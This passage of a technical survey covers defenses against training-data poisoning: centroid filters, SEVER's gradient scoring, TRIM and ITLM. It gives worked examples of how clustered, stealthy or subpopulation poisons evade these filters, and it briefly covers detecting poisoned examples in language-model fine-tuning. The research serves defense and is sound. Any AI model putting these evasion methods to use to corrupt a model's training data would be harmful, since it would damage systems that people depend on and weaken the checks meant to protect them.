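The filters also removed more points than the attacker added. On Enron, 3% poison meant 124 poisoned emails among 4,137 clean ones, and removing 5% of the whole set took out 213 emails. Removing 5% of each class separately could still leave poison behind. Spam made up only 30% of the clean emails, so if all 124 poisoned emails had been labelled spam, the filter would have removed only 68 emails from that class.

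Each filter made an assumption about poison that turned out to be false.

| Filter | Assumption | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Harmful points lie far from their centroid | With thousands of features, points inside the radius can do harm |
| Slab | Only the line between the centroids matters | Points within the limit can do harm in other directions |
| Fifth nearest neighbour | A poison has no close neighbours | The poisons were close to one another |
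| Residual after projection | Poison lies outside the main directions of the data | A tight group of poisons helps to determine the main directions |
| Loss | The model fits poison badly | The model had trained on the poison and fitted it well |

Checking points one at a time weakened the nearest-neighbour and projection filters most. Both work well when outliers arise independently, for example from faulty sensors, because two faulty readings are unlikely to land in the same place. A tight cluster of poisoned points defeats both, even if exact duplicates are deleted, because near copies work as well. According to Koh and colleagues, the attack would have been just as effective without these two filters.

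Although the sphere filter failed, it was essential, because without any limit on distance an attacker can change a linear model arbitrarily. The slab filter usually lowered the error by a few percentage points, which mattered on the image tasks. With 1% poison and no slab filter, the error reached 4% on MNIST-1-7, and 8% instead of 5% on Dogfish.

The centroids hardly moved in these attacks. On Enron, an attack that treated the clean data's feasible set as fixed did only a few points less damage than one that kept adjusting for the drift. This fits the bound above, since 3% poison moves a centroid by a small fraction of the radius. So a better estimate of the centroids would not have protected the text datasets, because their feasible sets were already too large, as they had been for the oracle filter in 2017. A stricter threshold might have helped somewhat, but the oracle filter used much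 tighter limits and still lost 11 points of accuracy on IMDB.

High loss was an unreliable sign of poison for a related reason. The scoring model tends to fit a group of similar poisons because doing so greatly reduces its training loss, and the poisons then have low loss themselves. Still, the loss filter was the hardest one to evade without exact knowledge of the defender. An older attack that was not designed to evade it reached only 10% error on Enron. When the defender trained for a single pass, or used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected, the loss filter cut the damage substantially while the other four did not.

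### Stronger regularization can make things worse

Regularization adds a penalty on large weights, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, to the training objective. This limits how much any one example can change the model, so it seems like a natural defense against poisoning.

Koh and colleagues tested this on Enron by varying the defender's $\lambda$ from 0.009 to 0.9 while keeping the poison fixed. The value chosen for clean data was 0.09. With the sphere filter, error generally rose with stronger regularization. This filter uses only the points' positions, so the same poisons passed it at every $\lambda$, and the extra error must have come from the model. They argue that a heavily penalized model cannot fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data less well and makes more mistakes on new emails. The result suggests that the attacks did not depend on overfitting, because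 stronger regularization would then have reduced the damage.

Weak regularization was not a dependable defense either. With $\lambda = 0.009$, one of the three attacks caused less than 10% error, but another caused 22%. Stronger regularization sometimes made the loss filter more effective, because the changed model no longer fitted some of the poisoned points and the filter removed them.

### Could a better outlier detector fix this?

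Koh and colleagues doubt that replacing the sphere and slab with a far more accurate model of real data would be a sufficient defense. They point out that even if the data follow a multivariate Gaussian and the defender models that distribution perfectly, an attacker can still badly distort the data's statistics.

To see why, imagine clean data with 784 independent, normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical point lies about $\sqrt{784} = 28$ from the mean. For this distribution, how likely a point is depends only on its distance from the mean. Now add 3 poisons for every 100 clean points, each at distance 28 and all in the same direction. A perfect model of the clean data would rate each of them as likely as a typical clean point. Together they move the mean by

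$$\frac{3 \times 28}{103} \approx 0.82$$

standard deviations in that direction. Clean points at the same distance would lie in many different directions, so their effects would mostly cancel out. Any filter that scores a point only by its likelihood would miss these poisons, because the evidence is in how the group lines up. Koh and colleagues saw more promise in estimators that come with a proof that they withstand a limited share of poison, and called for more work on those.

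### Learning from a stream of examples

Some models never have a fixed training set; a malware detector, for example, may update with each new file. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analysed filters in this setting. Examples arrive one at a time, the filter accepts or rejects each one, and the model takes a small gradient step on every accepted example. The defender computes the centroids from a clean starting set that the attacker cannot alter, so they do not drift.

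In the logistic regression model studied, each accepted example adds a positive multiple of $yx$ to the weights, so some attacks are provably impossible. In the example with centroids $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$ and a slab limit of 4, every accepted positive point has a first coordinate of at least 1, and every accepted negative point has one of at most $-1$. The first coordinate of $yx$ is therefore always at least 1, and the first weight can only increase. An attacker cannot reverse the classifier with any number of poisoned points.

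The proof no longer holds once the limit is loose enough to accept the origin, which in this example happens when the slab limit exceeds 8. The filter then accepts points near the origin in the direction the attacker needs, and the attacker can bring the model close to the chosen target with few poisons. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. For the sphere filter, the corresponding limit is the distance from the origin to the nearer centroid, which is 2 here. A filter that only caps the length of $x$ always accepts the origin, so it always has this weakness.

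In two dimensions, the sphere and slab filters protect about equally well against this reversal. With many features, the sphere's radius has to grow to accommodate all the harmless variation in the data, while the slab limit depends only on the spread along one line. The defender can therefore keep the slab tight without losing most of the clean points. However, the guarantee is only that the attacker cannot reach one particular target model, and poisons within the slab might still do harm by adding weight to the second coordinate.

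Wang and colleagues tested the filters on four tasks:

- breast cancer diagnosis, with 9 features
- MNIST ones against sevens, with 784 features
- pictures of bags against sandals, also with 784 features
- IMDB reviews, which they compressed to 100 features

In one set of experiments, the attacker knew the whole stream, could add 80 to 200 poisoned points, and tried to turn the model into its exact opposite. The slab filter was potentially the strongest defense, since the conditions for blocking the attack still held when it kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples. The cap on length was the weakest.

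In a more realistic set of experiments, the attacker supplied a tenth of the stream, at positions it did not choose, and tried to cause as many mistakes as possible while the model learned. The slab filter did best on all four tasks. The sphere filter beat the length cap on every task except IMDB. The error was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter limits slowed learning too much, and looser ones let in too much poison.

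The tasks also differed in difficulty, and Wang and colleagues illustrated the effect with two artificial tasks. In both, the attacker adds one poison for every ten clean examples, and the defender only caps the length of $x$. The first task has a single feature, whose sign gives the class. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples, because each clean example gives the model all the information it needs. The second task has 10,000 features, and each clean example involves just one of them. With a probability above 99%, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. Each clean example corrects only one of the 10,000 weights, so the attacker can corrupt the model faster than it learns. Text with many rare words is closer to the second task, and IMDB had the highest error of the four real datasets.

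These results are more favourable to the slab filter than those of 2018, where it reduced the error by only a few points. The settings differ in several ways that help the defender. The centroids came from trusted data, the model saw each example once, and the IMDB reviews had 100 features instead of 89,527. The attacker in the first set of experiments also aimed for an exact reversal of the model, which the slab filter is especially good at preventing.

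### Centroid filters in 2025 and 2026

The more recent mean-distance rule of Gulciftci and Gursoy reverses the sphere filter by removing points that lie too close to the centroid of the other class. This avoids the drift problem because all the poisons carry one label, so they don't affect the centroid used to test them.

An estimate of the poisoned class's centroid would be much less reliable. In the earlier example, suppose the attacker puts poisons with negative labels at $(2,0)$, one for every two clean negative points. The estimated negative centroid moves from $(-2,0)$ to about $(-0.67,0)$, a third of the way towards the positive class. The mean-distance rule measures from the positive centroid, which stays at $(2,0)$. The rule works only if the attacker poisons one class, because poisons in both would shift both centroids.

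Another change is to allow for the shape of each class. Steinhardt and colleagues had suggested using the covariance of the clean data, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. *TOFD* (2026) does something of this kind for split federated learning, in which many clients each run the first layers of a network on their own data and send the results to a server that trains the remaining layers. The method first identifies which classes are under attack and which clients look malicious. It then scores only the points those clients sent for those classes, using

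$$D_k(z) = (\phi(z)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (\phi(z)-\mu_k)$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the list of features for the point, and $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the centroid and covariance of class $k$ across all clients in the previous round. The server removes points whose score exceeds a threshold that depends on how spread out the class is.

Dividing by the covariance can reverse the sphere filter's ranking. Suppose the positive class in the example has a variance of 0.25 horizontally and 9 vertically, with no correlation between the two. The point $(2,3)$ then scores $9/9 = 1$, and $(0.5,0)$ scores $2.25/0.25 = 9$. The first point is twice as far from the class mean as the second, so it ranked higher under the sphere filter. Under $D_k$, the first is ordinary and the second is an outlier, as with the slab filter.

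This needs more examples than features, because otherwise the covariance estimate cannot be inverted. The formula would therefore not work directly on 25,000 reviews with 89,527 word features. It is better suited to the shorter lists of features that a neural network produces. The centroid and covariance also come from an earlier round of training, so any poison that the filter missed in that round could distort both.

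## SEVER: filtering gradients with robust statistics, 2018–2019

The estimators that Koh and colleagues recommended come from robust statistics, which studies how well one can estimate a quantity when part of the data is wrong. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) turned one of these estimators into a filter that scores each training point by its gradient. The filter can find a group of poisons that all push the model the same way, even if each one looks ordinary by itself.

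### Estimating a mean when some points are arbitrary

Suppose a defender draws $n$ points from a population to estimate its mean. An adversary inspects the points, replaces any $\varepsilon n$ of them with its own, and returns the full set without marking which points it changed. Statisticians call this the strong contamination model. In the weaker additive model, the adversary can only add points. SEVER's theory covers the strong model, but its experiments used additive attacks.

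When each point is a single number, the median solves the problem. If 5% of the points lie far out on one side, the median moves only from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile of the clean points, a shift of 0.066 standard deviations for normally distributed data.

If the median is taken separately for each feature, the small errors add up. Suppose the clean points have 100 independent features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each outlier has the value 1 in every feature. Each of the 100 medians is then off by 0.066, so the whole estimate is off by $0.066 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.66$. With 10,000 features it would be off by 6.6. The plain average has slightly smaller errors, 0.5 and 5, but they grow just as fast.

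Deleting the longest points doesn't help, because each outlier has length $\sqrt{100} = 10$, about the same as a clean point. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) considers deleting every point longer than $2\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and averaging the rest. The cutoff here would be 20. This rule is optimal only when $d$ is small.

The Tukey median dates from 1975 and has an error that does not grow with the dimension, but *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that it is hard to compute. Two papers from around 2016 gave the first efficient algorithms. One used filtering, and *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) tested an improved version of it. In those tests, the error of every earlier method grew with the dimension, while the filter's error stayed almost indistinguishable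 from ordinary sampling noise.

The filter relies on a simple relation between the mean and the variance. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the points sits at distance $L$ from the clean mean, all in the same direction. Together they move the average by $\delta = \varepsilon L$. They also raise the variance along that direction by

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)L^2 = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

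A small group therefore cannot move the average far without creating a large variance in some direction. The defender can look for the direction with the largest variance. If that variance is no larger than clean data would produce, the average is safe to use. Otherwise, the defender removes the points farthest out along that direction and checks again.

### Training, scoring and removing

To apply this to machine learning, Diakonikolas and colleagues treated the gradients as the points. Training stops roughly where the average gradient is zero, so poisons affect the final model by shifting that average. To have a large effect, poisons must have large gradients that point systematically in one direction.

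Let $f_i(w)$ be the loss of training point $i$ under a model with parameters $w$. SEVER repeats these steps:

1. Train the model in the usual way on the current set $S$, which at first contains every point. This gives parameters $w$.
2. Compute the per-example gradient $\nabla f_i(w)$ for each point in $S$.
3. Compute their average $\hat\nabla$ and subtract it from each gradient.
4. Stack the centred gradients as the rows of a matrix $G$ and find its top right singular vector $v$. This is the direction in which the gradients vary most.
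5. Score each point by its squared projection onto that direction, $\tau_i = \big((\nabla f_i(w) - \hat\nabla)\cdot v\big)^2$.
6. If the variance along $v$ is below a threshold, stop and return $w$. Otherwise remove points with high scores and start again from step 1.

In the theoretical version, step 6 draws a cut-off uniformly at random between 0 and the highest score and deletes every point that scores at or above it, so a point's chance of removal is proportional to its score. In the experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler rule that deletes the highest-scoring points, a fixed share of the data, in each of a fixed number of rounds. With this rule, the defender has to estimate the poison rate to choose the share.

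They also considered running a robust mean estimate at every step of training. But a filtering step takes more computation than a gradient step, and in their experience most filtering steps removed nothing. SEVER therefore trains to the end before it filters, and it works with any standard training procedure.

### Gradient length against shared direction

Suppose a model has 100 parameters and 1,000 training points. For 950 clean points, each gradient coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, so a typical gradient has length 10. The other 50 points are poisons whose gradients also have length 10 but all point in the same direction $u$. A filter based on gradient length can't separate the two groups.

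Along $u$, the average over all 1,000 gradients is $50 \times 10 / 1000 = 0.5$. The variance along $u$ is

$$\frac{950 \cdot 1 + 50 \cdot 10^2}{1000} - 0.5^2 = 5.7$$

In any direction perpendicular to $u$, the poisons contribute nothing and the variance is about 0.95. Chance raises the variance in some of these directions, but with 950 clean points in 100 dimensions the largest would be about 1.7, still far below the 5.7 along $u$. The top singular vector therefore lies close to $u$.

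| | Clean points | Poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 950 | 50 |
| Gradient length | about 10 | 10 |
| Score along $u$ | about 1.25 on average | 90.25 |
| Sum of scores | about 1,188 | about 4,512 |

Each poisoned point scores $(10-0.5)^2 = 90.25$, and a clean point scores $1 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$ on average. The random cut-off removes all 50 poisoned points in the first round because they share the highest score. It also removes about 13 clean points.

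If the 50 poisoned gradients had pointed in random directions, no direction would stand out and SEVER would miss them. But they would mostly cancel out, moving the average gradient by about 0.07 instead of 0.5.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns the steepness of the true average loss at the parameters SEVER returns. At a perfect minimum the steepness is zero. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 9 in 10, it is no more than

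$$\gamma + O(\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon})$$

Here $\gamma$ is the imprecision of the training procedure, $\varepsilon$ is the contaminated share of the data and $\sigma$ bounds the spread of the clean gradients. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters $d$. If the loss is convex, with a single valley, the bound on steepness also limits how far the loss can be above its minimum.

SEVER's guarantee mainly requires that the clean gradients have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, for every setting of the parameters that training might reach. Their average must also lie within $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of its true value, which requires enough data. The error does not grow with the dimension, but the number of training points needed to meet these conditions does.

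The covariance condition limits how many clean points SEVER removes. When the variance along $v$ exceeds the threshold, clean points can contribute only a limited part of it, so the poisons account for at least half of the total score. Since a point's chance of removal is proportional to its score, each round removes on average at least as many poisons as clean points. The number of poisons still in the set plus clean points already removed therefore does not grow on average. It starts at no more than $\varepsilon n$, and with probability 9 in 10 it never exceeds $10\varepsilon n$. In that case SEVER removes at most $11\varepsilon n$ points in total, a loose bound that allows it to delete up to 11% of the data when 1% is poisoned.

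### Predicting drug activity

The first test on real data was a regression task, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. Here it predicted how active a compound is against a protein. The data had 3,084 training examples and 1,000 test examples, each with 410 features.

The attack added nearly identical outliers that cancelled the relation between the features and the activity values. A model trained on the mixture learns weights close to zero and predicts almost the same value for every compound. Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the attack's two settings so that the outliers passed a set of simpler filters, which scored points by loss, gradient length, distance from the mean, or distance of the gradient from the average gradient. The last filter differs from SEVER only in using the whole length of the centred gradient instead of its projection onto one direction.

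With 10 outliers for every 100 clean examples, SEVER's mean squared error on the test set was 1.42. The alternatives ranged from 1.51 to 2.33, and the error without outliers was 1.23. The outliers therefore added 0.19 to the error with SEVER, a third less than the 0.28 they added with the best alternative. Most of the other filters did worse than no filter because they removed mainly clean examples, which gave the remaining outliers more weight. SEVER's error stayed fairly small when Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the attack against it.

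SEVER ran for four rounds here, each removing a fraction of the data equal to half the outlier rate, so at a 10% outlier rate it deleted nearly a fifth of the training set. Its advantage appeared only once outliers exceeded about 5.5%. With few outliers, every method did better than training on the clean data, apparently because the original dataset contained some natural outliers that all of them removed.

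### Spam, and poisons that hide behind other poisons

The second test used the Enron emails and the 2018 attacks that had broken the five filters. Diakonikolas and colleagues generated many versions of these attacks and reported the worst result for each defense. They centred the gradients and removed points separately for spam and legitimate mail.

| Poison on Enron | Worst error with SEVER | Worst error with the other methods |
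|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% |
| 1%, two rounds | 7.34% | 13.43–20.48% |
| 3%, two rounds | 13.53% | higher than SEVER's |
| 3%, three rounds, on the six worst attacks | at most 7.4% | not reported |

At 3% poison, SEVER's error stayed at or below 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks. The other six did much more damage because, in the first round, the model fitted some of the poisons so well that they had zero hinge loss and therefore no gradient. SEVER gives such points very low scores.

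Suppose a poison labelled as spam contains one unusual word with a value of 2 and nothing else. Other poisons have already pushed that word's weight up to 0.6, so the weighted sum is 1.2 and the poison's loss and gradient are both zero. Once SEVER removes the other poisons and trains again, the weight falls to 0.2. The sum is now 0.4, the loss is 0.6 and the gradient has length 2, so SEVER can find the poison in the next round.

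On Enron, the first round caught the poisons with extreme scores, and several that had not stood out got large scores in the second. By the third round, nearly all the remaining poisons stood out. Diakonikolas and colleagues reduced the share removed per round when they added the third, so the improvement did not come from deleting more emails. A single round would have missed the hidden poisons, however good the score.

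The filter still removed many more emails than the attacker had added. Since spam is the smaller class, the share removed from each class had to be large enough to catch every poisoned email if the attacker labelled them all as spam. At 3% poison, the filter removed about 5% of each class in each of the two rounds, or roughly 400 emails in total to catch 124. The attacks were designed to beat other filters, and an attack designed specifically against SEVER may do more damage than the worst of this fixed collection.

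### The limits that its authors stated

The first limit is the covariance condition, because gradients on real data often vary a great deal in a few directions and little in the rest. In the example with 100 parameters, suppose the clean gradients also had a variance of 25 along a direction perpendicular to $u$, for instance because the training set contained two very different kinds of email. That direction would become the top singular vector. The poisons would score almost zero along it, so SEVER would delete clean emails. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggested designing a version that could tolerate a few high-variance directions in the clean data.

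Diakonikolas and colleagues also wanted an error that shrinks faster than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ as the poison rate $\varepsilon$ falls. With $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, cutting the poison rate to a quarter only halves the error. Better rates are possible if the data are known to be Gaussian. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), filtering then achieves an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ under strong contamination. At 1% poison and ignoring constants, that is about 0.02 instead of 0.1. But training data is rarely Gaussian, and the group thought the square root was probably the best possible without stronger assumptions.

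Their third suggestion was to apply SEVER to learned features. SEVER works best when the data have many roughly independent features that each help to predict the label. A neural network could learn to produce such features, but it would have to learn them from data known to be clean.

### Applying it to neural networks

The theorem also covers neural networks, but guarantees much less for them. Their loss is not convex, so a point where it is nearly flat is not necessarily a good model. They also have far more parameters than training points, and with so many dimensions the largest variance in clean data is large by chance alone. For $n$ independent points with variance 1 in each of $d$ dimensions, it is about

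$$\left(1 + \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2$$

Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, examined how this affects the mean-estimation filters on which SEVER builds. The filter they tested keeps removing points until the largest variance falls below $1 + 3\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which is about 1.45 for 5% contamination. In the worked example, the clean points alone would exceed this threshold, so the filter would keep deleting them after removing all 50 poisons. Anderson and Phillips added a term of size $\sqrt{d/n}$ to the threshold. With this and a few other changes, the better methods usually matched the average of the clean points, even when there were more dimensions than points.

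Quantum entropy scoring, a 2019 successor to SEVER, did best overall. It scores each point along all directions at once, giving much more weight to directions with high variance. If an attacker splits the poisons into two groups that push in different directions, SEVER may need a round for each, whereas quantum entropy scoring can catch both together. Anderson and Phillips also tried the methods on the internal vectors of language and image models and found that they could estimate the mean considerably better than the plain average. But the advantage of quantum entropy scoring depended on the clean data being roughly Gaussian, and the tests measured only how well each method estimated the mean, not the accuracy of a model trained on the filtered data.

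Each round of SEVER also requires another full training run. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) gives a mean-estimation filter that needs only a few rounds even for large datasets and runs in time nearly proportional to the size of the data. SEVER would still have to retrain a network between rounds if it used this filter.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) tested SEVER on a network that classified faces by gender. The attacker chose a small cluster of similar faces and added other images of the same kind with the wrong label, to ruin the classifier for that group while leaving its overall accuracy almost unchanged. The defender trained only the network's last layer, about 8,000 of its 134 million parameters, on 7,000 images. By the formula above, independent gradients would have a largest variance, from chance alone, of about 4 for the last layer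 and more than 19,000 for the whole network. Real gradients are far from independent, so the second figure is only a rough indication of scale.

The defender in this test knew the exact number of poisons. With two poisons for every genuine image in the cluster, the attack lowered accuracy on the four worst-hit clusters by 24 to 48 percentage points. SEVER reduced the drop to 17 or 18 points on all four. With one poison for every two genuine images, SEVER nearly eliminated the damage on two clusters but did not help on another, where accuracy dropped 12 points without SEVER and 13 with it.

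A simulation in the same study shows one way this can happen. It used three groups of 20 points each and added 30 poisons to the second. Poisons outnumbered genuine points in that group, so the model learned the poisons' label and the genuine points had high loss. A filter that removes high-loss points then deleted the real data, and SEVER gave similar results. These results are consistent with the theorem, which bounds only the loss averaged over all inputs, because an attack that ruins the classifier for 1% of people barely changes that average.

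Indiscriminate attacks do less damage to neural networks, at least at low poison rates, so a filter has less to prevent. With 3% poison and no defense, the attack in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* lowered accuracy on MNIST by 1.5 points for a simple network and 1.1 points for a convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a deeper network's accuracy by 5.5 points.

SEVER has more difficulty when an attacker can add many poisons that are each only slightly unusual. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that balances damage against the risk of detection and tested it on four regression datasets, including loan interest rates and house prices. The attacker knew the training data and the model, but not the defense. On linear models, SEVER generally worked well at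 low poison rates and worse at high ones. When the attack prioritized stealth, most of the defenses they tested, which included SEVER, left the model with a larger error than no defense at all. They also tested feed-forward neural networks on two of the datasets, where most defenses again performed poorly and generally helped less than on linear models.

Many weak poisons are harder to find than a few strong ones because they add less variance for the same shift in the mean. To move the average gradient by 0.6, a 5% share of poisons has to add about 6.8 to the variance along their shared direction, while a 30% share adds only 0.84, less than the clean data's own variance of 1. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that at high rates the poisons may also pull the model so far towards themselves that their gradients become smaller than those of the clean points. They argue that high poison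 rates are plausible for sensor data, because many devices come from the same supplier and share the same weakness.

Their own defense, BayesClean, fits a linear model that estimates its own uncertainty, then rejects points too far outside the predicted range. It does not need the poison rate as an input. It did better than most other defenses once the rate exceeded roughly 20% to 30%, though the neural networks remained harder to protect than the linear models.

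*GradSentry* (2026) also avoids this problem. During language-model fine-tuning, it scores each example by the internal structure of its own gradient instead of a direction shared with other examples. In the paper's tests, the filter caught every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%.

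## Removing the points with the highest loss, 2018–2020

SEVER trains a model, removes suspicious points and trains again. Several methods from the same period run a similar loop but use a simpler score, the loss of each point. A loss filter that scores the data only once can miss poisons. In the 2018 tests on linear classifiers, the scoring model had trained on the poisons and fitted them well, so they had low loss. Repeating the loop can expose them, as it did with SEVER, but only if the early rounds remove mostly poisons.

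### Fit, keep, refit

Suppose the defender has $n$ points and wants to keep a share $\alpha$ of them. The trimmed loss of a model is the sum of its $\lfloor \alpha n \rfloor$ smallest losses, and the defender looks for the model that minimizes it:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \min_{S:\,|S| = \lfloor \alpha n \rfloor} \; \sum_{i \in S} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This requires choosing the parameters $\theta$ and the subset $S$ together. There are more than $10^{200}$ ways to choose 1,000 points out of 1,200, so trying them all is impossible. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) note that the exact problem is hard even for linear regression.

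Each half of the problem is easy, though. For a fixed model, the best subset consists of the points with the lowest loss. For a fixed subset, ordinary training finds the best model. The defender can therefore alternate:

1. Train a model on all the points, or on a random subset.
2. Compute the loss of every point, including points removed earlier.
3. Keep the share $\alpha$ with the lowest loss.
4. Train on those points and go back to step 2, until the kept set stops changing.

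Unlike in SEVER, a point that the filter removed by mistake can come back in a later round. If training finds the best fit each time, no step can raise the trimmed loss, so the procedure eventually settles on a subset, though it may be the wrong one.

### The same procedure with two different outliers

Suppose we fit a line $y = wx$ to four clean points, (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). The least-squares solution is $w = \sum xy / \sum x^2$, which gives $w = 1$ for these points. We then add one outlier, and the defender keeps four of the five points.

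| | Outlier (4, −10) | Outlier (10, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ with all five points | −26/30 = −0.87 | −86/114 = −0.75 |
| Error on (3, 3) | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Error on the outlier | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Point removed | the outlier | (3, 3) |
| $w$ after refitting | 1 | −0.90 |

With the outlier at (4, −10), one round is enough to remove it. With the outlier at (10, −10), the procedure instead removes the clean point (3, 3), and the new line passes closer to the outlier. The error on (3, 3) rises to 5.7 and the error on the outlier falls to 1.0, so the next round keeps the same four points and the procedure never removes the outlier.

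Filtering by loss keeps the outlier at $x = 10$ because it is so far from the other inputs. Changing $w$ by 0.1 moves the prediction there by 1, but the prediction at $x = 3$ by only 0.3. Least squares therefore fits the outlier closely and leaves larger errors at the other points.

The trimmed loss is still lowest at the right answer, $w = 1$, where it is 0, compared with about 19 for the line on which the procedure settles. Whether the procedure reaches $w = 1$ depends on which points it starts from. If the defender starts from a random four of the five points, three of the five possible subsets lead to $w = 1$ when the outlier is at (4, −10). When the outlier is at (10, −10), only the subset that excludes it does. With five points, the defender can try every starting subset and keep the result with the lowest trimmed loss. But with 200 poisons among 1,200 points, a random starting subset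 of 1,000 will contain about 167 poisons.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe a defense called Proda, which draws many random groups of points and fits a linear model to each. For each model, it keeps the points with the lowest errors and refits. It then chooses the refitted model with the lowest error. Smaller groups are more likely to contain no poison. If 10% of the points are poisoned, a group of 20 is clean about 12% of the time. But an unpenalized linear fit needs at least as many points as features, and with 275 features, the chance that a group of 275 points is clean is about one in four trillion.

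### TRIM: predicting doses, interest rates and house prices

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, applied the alternating procedure to poisoned regression data and called it TRIM. They first built stronger attacks, in which the attacker copies some real training points and moves each one's target value to the opposite end of the allowed range. The attacker then adjusts the points step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error.

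They tested this on 1,400 records from each of three datasets: doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. Poison made up 4% to 20% of the training set. The models were ridge regression and LASSO, two kinds of linear regression that penalize large weights. With 20% poison, LASSO's predicted warfarin dose for the median patient changed by 139%. On house prices, the attack raised ridge regression's mean squared error 60-fold.

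TRIM brought the error to within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in every case. On the house prices, LASSO with TRIM did 6% better than LASSO on the original data. The older defenses were unreliable. RANSAC, which fits random subsets and discards points far from the fit, left ridge regression with 4.66 times the unpoisoned error. Huber regression, which penalizes large errors less steeply than least squares, more than tripled the error of the undefended ridge model. RONI raised the undefended model's error by 18%, because it measures the effect of one point at a time and each of these poisons had little effect alone. RONI also took about 16 seconds on the house prices, compared with 0.02 seconds for TRIM.

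Three conditions of the experiment favored TRIM. It received the exact number of poisons as an input. The attacker optimized the poisons against ordinary regression, not TRIM, and this optimization pushes each poison's target value away from the regression line, which produces the large errors that TRIM uses to identify poisons. The attacker also had to keep every feature between 0 and 1, the range of the clean data, so no single feature could be as extreme as in the (10, −10) example.

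Jagielski and colleagues also proved a bound that holds for any poison. Let $n$ be the number of clean points and $\rho$ the number of poisons per clean point. The clean set is one of the subsets that the defender could choose, so the best possible trimmed loss is no higher than the total loss $nL^*$ of the model trained on clean data alone. At least $(1-\rho)n$ of the $n$ kept points are clean, and their share of the loss can't exceed the total. Their mean squared error is therefore at most

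$$\frac{L^*}{1-\rho}$$

With 20 poisons per 100 clean points, this is 1.25 times the clean loss.

However, the bound applies only to the global minimum of the trimmed loss. TRIM always stops after a finite number of rounds, usually a few dozen at most, but it may stop at a local minimum like the one in the (10, −10) example. The bound also leaves out up to $\rho n$ clean points, on which the model can be arbitrarily wrong, so an attack on a small group of inputs could succeed without violating the bound.

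### ITLM: from regression to neural networks

Shen and Sanghavi called their version Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization (ITLM) and also applied it to neural networks. They based it on four experiments with different kinds of bad data, in which they recorded which training examples the network classified correctly after every epoch. Early in training, the network was more accurate on the clean examples than on the bad ones.

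Their proof covers simpler models. In the linear case, clean points follow $y = \langle\theta^*, x\rangle$ plus noise of size $\sigma$. The bad points have arbitrary values of $y$, but the attacker does not choose their $x$. If the clean share of the data is large enough and the defender keeps a smaller share than that, then with high probability each round gives

$$\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta^*\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\theta_t - \theta^*\| + C\sigma$$

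where $C$ is a constant. The distance to the true parameters at least halves in every round until it is comparable to the noise. More data does not remove the last term, and simulations with 100 features confirmed that with large noise, the error stopped shrinking as the dataset grew.

The proof requires every large subset of the points to determine the model about equally well. The (10, −10) example violates this, because the outlier contributes 100 of the total $\sum x^2 = 114$. So the result applies to wrong labels on ordinary inputs, but not to an attacker who can place points anywhere.

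For neural networks, ITLM starts each round from new random weights. On CIFAR-10, Shen and Sanghavi ran four rounds with early stopping (fewer training epochs than usual), then four rounds of full training. The share of training data they kept was five percentage points below the share that was actually clean. The table gives test accuracy in percent. With "systematic" errors, all mislabelled images of one class have the same wrong label.

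| Wrong labels | Training on everything | ITLM | Training on clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, random | 73.6 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| 50%, random | 64.7 | 82.5 | 89.3 |
| 70%, random | 49.6 | 64.7 | 85.8 |
| 40%, systematic | 62.0 | 81.0 | 90.1 |

Repeating the filtering accounted for much of the gain in some settings. On a small sample of MNIST with 40% systematic errors, accuracy was 66.7% without a filter, 70.3% after removing the points far from their class centroid, 74.3% after one round of ITLM and 85.0% after five.

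Repeated refitting can also make the selection worse. In another experiment, Shen and Sanghavi trained a network to generate handwritten digits from a set that also contained pictures of clothing. When clothing made up 30% of the set, the share of digits among the selected images rose from 70% to 97% in five rounds. When it made up 40%, the procedure kept the clothing and started to filter out the digits. As with the outlier at (10, −10), the model had fitted the wrong points, and each refit then favored them more.

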